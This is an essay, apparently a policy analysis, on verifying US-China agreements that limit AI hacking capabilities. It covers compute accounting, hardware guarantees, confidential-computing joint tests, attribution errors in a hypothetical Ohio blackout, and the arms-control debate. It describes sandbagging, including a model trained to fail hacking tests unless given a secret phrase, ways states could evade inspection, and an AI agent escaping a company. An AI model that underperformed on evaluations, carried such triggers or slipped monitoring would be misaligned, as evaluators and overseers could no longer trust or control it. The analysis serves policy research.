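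With the sensors, for example, a company might declare that it had spent March training a medical model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and see whether they got the same result. They would then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the site had done in total. If the medical model accounted for only half of it, the company would have to explain what the rest was used for.

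Using several methods together can make up for weaknesses in each. If each method has a chance d of exposing a violation, and the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one of n methods exposes it is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Three methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if they failed independently. But some of the six methods might fail together, since a security service that frightened whistleblowers into silence could also tell staff what to say in interviews. Baker and colleagues think governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The team expects cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

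An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful because inspectors can often use physical access in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. However, more access exposes more secrets, and Coe and Vaynman found that this has prevented many arms agreements.

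One of the survey's more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could, for instance, let a group of 128 chips send out enough data to answer customers' questions but too little to join a large training run. But an AI agent that breaks into networks also works by sending out text, so the restriction would slow the training of new models without preventing attacks that use existing ones.

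In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building compliance checks into the hardware. A small security processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would monitor the chip's work. It could prove to outsiders that a data centre in Shanghai had followed the rules, without showing them the model. Some versions could also block forbidden work.

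Both governments would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American design on faith. Each side could instead make its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors produced different results.

Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they examined one in every 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of n altered devices would be

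1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 1,000 altered devices but only about 1% for ten. A secret training run would need many altered devices. According to Aarne and Petrie, a few would be enough to break rules about how people use a model, and one might be enough to smuggle a model out.

### Why the schemes fit training better than hacking

All three proposals work best when the forbidden activity needs a lot of equipment. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still have small amounts of computing power outside the system. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, in case a state spread a training run across many of them, but the inspectors would still be looking for training.

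A hacking operation can be much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into AISI's hardest range. Suppose inspectors can measure the total computing of a 10,000-chip data centre to within 1%. Up to 100 chips could then do undeclared work unnoticed. If a hacking agent needed eight chips, 12 agents could work at once and make 576 attempts of 15 hours each in a month. The chip numbers and the margin of error are invented, but Baker and colleagues also expect small uses to go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They think records from the chips or the cables might be precise enough to reveal such uses, if anyone can make those methods secure.

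Intelligence agencies might not catch what other checks miss. Scher and Thiergart expect that spies could often detect a secret advanced model from its effects on an economy or an army, but they say its use in cyber operations or AI research may be hard to detect. A state could also avoid its own monitored data centres by running a downloaded model on rented computers abroad.

Accounting for chips could therefore help a country detect that a rival was building a stronger model, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether the rival was using an existing model to hack one of the country's hospitals.

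### Limits on ability, and joint testing

The two governments could instead promise not to deploy any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Inspectors would then have to test the models. The developer would worry that the inspectors might steal the weights, and the inspectors would worry that the developer might copy their test.

A technique called confidential computing could protect both. Each side would encrypt its material and send it to a chip that runs only a program both sides have read in advance. The chip would release only a verdict, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". AISI has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Scher and Thiergart say that Nvidia's version isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which matters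 if the other government controls the building where the chip is kept.

Even a perfectly secure test covers only the model the developer provides. A state could submit its second-best model and keep the best one for its intelligence agency. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that customers were using the tested model, but this would not detect a model kept secret. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public products would miss private uses, including cyberattacks. Joint testing would therefore depend on the chip accounting to show that no stronger model existed. Even that might not be enough, because adapting an existing model for hacking takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

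A model can also score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might train it to fail at hacking unless the instructions contain a secret phrase, or the model might underperform without anyone having intended it. Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by accident, as AISI's did before they spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule out sandbagging in sufficiently advanced systems. An agreement on abilities would depend on trusting that a model that fails to break into a test network is unable to do so, and a failure is much weaker evidence of a model's ability than a success.

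Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with an inspection under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Experts from either country could check the reading, and a missile did not emit fewer neutrons when it was being inspected. No comparable measurement exists for AI.

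Sharing the test is also a problem. If Britain gave Chinese testers a copy of Zero Energy, Chinese developers could train models on it, and Chinese hackers would learn what British experts consider a well-defended network. Sharing a test built around an unknown flaw would also reveal the flaw. If Britain kept the test secret, Chinese developers might fear that it was designed to extract information beyond the test result. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might jointly build an AI "evaluations bot" and trust it with both sides' secrets. Few governments would want to be the first to trust an AI in this way after GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations.

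Joint testing could still help if governments didn't treat it as proof of compliance. Both sides already have the same open-weight models, so AISI and a Chinese laboratory could run an old test on the same files and compare results. If the model succeeded in one of ten attempts in one side's test and eight of ten in the other's, they would know their methods differed before anyone proposed a threshold.

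Daley recommends joint work on the monitoring tools. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones, to find out what each tool can detect, what sensitive information it reveals and how soon it provides a warning.

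### Limits on release and targets, and notice of incidents

A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would be the easiest of these limits to check, because any government can download published weights and test them. A cheating state could claim that thieves had leaked the weights, or publish a model just below the threshold and let others improve it. Other governments would probably notice the publication within days, but by then nobody could take the model back. China would also give up more than the United States under the ban, because its best-known developers publish their weights and the leading American ones mostly don't. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China releases free models partly to undercut American companies, which would give China another reason to refuse.

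Limits on targets have a longer history. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentions Microsoft's 2017 call for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and a narrower 2023 plan from the German Council on Foreign Relations, in which pairs of states would declare that they would not conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure. The Carnegie proposal warns that governments may resist binding prohibitions, and considers duties to protect infrastructure more promising. A duty to keep hospitals' software up to date is easier to check than a duty not to attack them, because inspectors can examine the hospital without having to identify an attacker.

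A victim would usually notice a serious breach at once, but it might have to reveal its own weaknesses and intelligence sources to prove who was responsible. A state could hide its role by using criminals or another country's model. If the rule covered only damage, a state could also prepare attacks for years without breaking it.

If an agreement required governments to report incidents, an inspector checking compliance would need developers' records of what their models had done, including in secret tests. Those records would show which safeguards had failed and might reveal an unreleased model. A government could break the rule by not reporting an incident, and nobody would find out if the victim never noticed the intrusion.

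| Limit on | What an inspector would need to see | Secrets at risk | How cheating could go unseen | When others would find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chips, power use and records of the work done | Computing capacity, secret projects, training methods | Hidden or scattered data centres | Possibly during the run, which takes months |
| Ability shown in tests | The model, running on a test | Weights and test questions | A hidden model, or one that underperforms | Perhaps only after an attack |
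| Release of weights | The published files | Almost none | A staged leak, or a model just under the threshold | Within days, but too late to recall it |
| Use against named targets | Damage and technical traces | The victim's weaknesses and intelligence sources | Proxies, borrowed models, long preparation | Damage at once, culprit in weeks or months |
| Notice of incidents | Developers' records of tests and operations | Failed safeguards, unreleased models | Silence | When the victim notices, or never |

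### A blackout in Ohio

In April 2026 Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Cyberwar's New Frontier* in Foreign Affairs. They regard autonomous cyber agents as a new kind of national security threat that existing laws were not designed for, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. The article calls on governments to build defences and rules that would detect these agents, protect critical infrastructure and make clear who is responsible. IAPS says they also want new international norms, which could include an agreement between the United States and China to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure.

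Such a ban would be modest enough to be realistic, because both governments could keep their autonomous agents and use them for espionage. Just Security notes that American cyber policy now treats these agents as tools for offensive disruption as well as defence, so Washington would be unlikely to give them up.

Suppose both governments have accepted the ban, and the power then fails across a city in Ohio, forcing its hospitals onto generators. Storms or worn-out equipment usually cause blackouts, so the electricity company first has to find out whether anyone attacked it. Four days later, its technicians find commands that no employee sent, along with traces of an AI agent running on a Chinese open-weight model. The traces do little to identify who was responsible, since anyone can download the model.

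After six weeks, American intelligence agencies conclude that the Chinese government ordered the attack. Their best evidence comes from inside a Chinese network, and publishing that evidence would lose them their access. Washington privately accuses Beijing, which denies it and asks for the electricity company's technical records. Those records would show a foreign intelligence service how the local grid works.

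An example with invented numbers shows how often such an accusation could be wrong. Suppose 1,000 blackouts have ordinary causes and intruders cause another 50. Investigators recognise 40 of the 50 attacks, but they also mistake 1% of the ordinary blackouts, or ten, for attacks. Ten of their 50 accusations would then be wrong.

The Chinese government ordered ten of the 40 recognised attacks, and criminals, other governments and stray AI agents caused the other 30. Investigators correctly blame Beijing for eight of its ten. Beijing had no part in the other 30 attacks or the ten false alarms, but investigators wrongly blame it for 10% of those 40 cases, or four.

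The ban covers only autonomous attacks, so if a person approved the final step in four of the eight attacks that investigators correctly traced to Beijing, those four would not be breaches. The United States would probably still accuse Beijing of a breach in all eight cases, because the damage would look the same whether or not a person had approved the final step.

| What investigators conclude | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
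|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder caused the blackout | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| The Chinese government ordered it | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| The Chinese government ordered it and no human approved it | 4 | 8 | 67% |

Limiting the ban to autonomous attacks therefore doubles the share of accusations that are wrong. A ban on all attacks against power grids would be easier to police. But the narrower ban is easier to sign, partly because it leaves armed forces the option of attacking an enemy's grid in a war, which they may want to keep.

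A successful ban would also make accusations less reliable. If Beijing ordered only two of the recognised attacks instead of ten, investigators would correctly blame it for about 1.6 of them on average. They would still wrongly blame it four times, so 71% of their accusations against the Chinese government would be false.

A second team of investigators could reduce the number of wrong accusations. Suppose it confirmed 80% of the correct accusations and 10% of the wrong ones. In the original example, about 6.4 correct accusations and 0.4 wrong ones would remain, so about 6% of the remaining accusations would be wrong. But more of the guilty would escape. The second team would also have to be independent, because if both teams relied on the same forged activity log, they would make the same mistake.

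Governments could also agree in advance on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive inspections, temporary shutdowns of computing sites and partial penalties. In the Ohio case, Washington could ask Beijing what its data centres were doing that night, but a single agent might be too small to show up in the answer.

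They also suggest that the country hosting the computers should normally detect and report a violation before foreigners do, so its silence would count against it. This would give Beijing a reason to watch Chinese companies closely, but it would also make Beijing look guilty if it honestly missed an agent that escaped from one of them.

The ban could still be worth having. Without it, Ohio would suffer the same blackout and investigators would have the same doubts, but the attacker would not have broken a promise. The danger is that an agreement would give an uncertain accusation more weight, and a president who had accused China of breaking it would find it harder to do nothing.

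### The dispute over arms control for AI

In the summer of 2026, arms-control specialists debated whether governments should attempt agreements like these. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) called for restraint before a technology becomes militarised or difficult to restrict, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in Arms Control Today. In April they had helped bring together more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

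Shaw and colleagues accept that treaties that count weapons are poorly suited to AI. They therefore want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on shared standards early, while companies can still change how they design and release their models. They focus mainly on nuclear and biological weapons. For cyber operations, much of that early period has passed, because armed forces and intelligence agencies are already adopting the models. There may still be time to set standards for systems that would retaliate automatically, since no government is known to have deployed one.

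Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think treating AI as a weapon is a mistake. They describe AI as a general-purpose industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people, and argue that the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control don't suit it.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count hacking ability as inspectors count missiles, but their preferred policy of denying China advanced chips also depends on tracking where chips go. They describe how badly this has gone. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters had earlier found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If smuggling makes a treaty on chips impossible to enforce, it also weakens export controls. They could reply that export controls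 don't require trust in Beijing. Their argument also has little force against a ban on blacking out cities, which doesn't require anyone to count chips.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, agree more with Shaw and colleagues about the danger and with Dodge and Hochberg about the timing. They think that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now" because countries are still working out what they want from AI. For now, they favour confidence-building measures and research by AI specialists into what inspectors could measure.

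Daley thinks limited monitoring is possible but warns that its problems can make one another worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less information, so they become less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools don't necessarily help, because they extract more secrets as well as more evidence of cheating from the same records.

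He proposes two ways to slow this cycle, though he doubts that either would end it. The first is for designers to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors have collected and kept. The second is for independent experts to test possible ways of cheating in advance, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.

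Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead in AI would last. Daley's bargain makes sense if both governments expect any lead to be temporary, because each would then gain from knowing what the other was about to build. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States can stay ahead by moving as quickly as possible. AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months suggests that leads in this field don't last long. But Daley accepts that a large enough lead could become permanent, and an American official who expected the next model to create such a lead would have no reason to warn Beijing.
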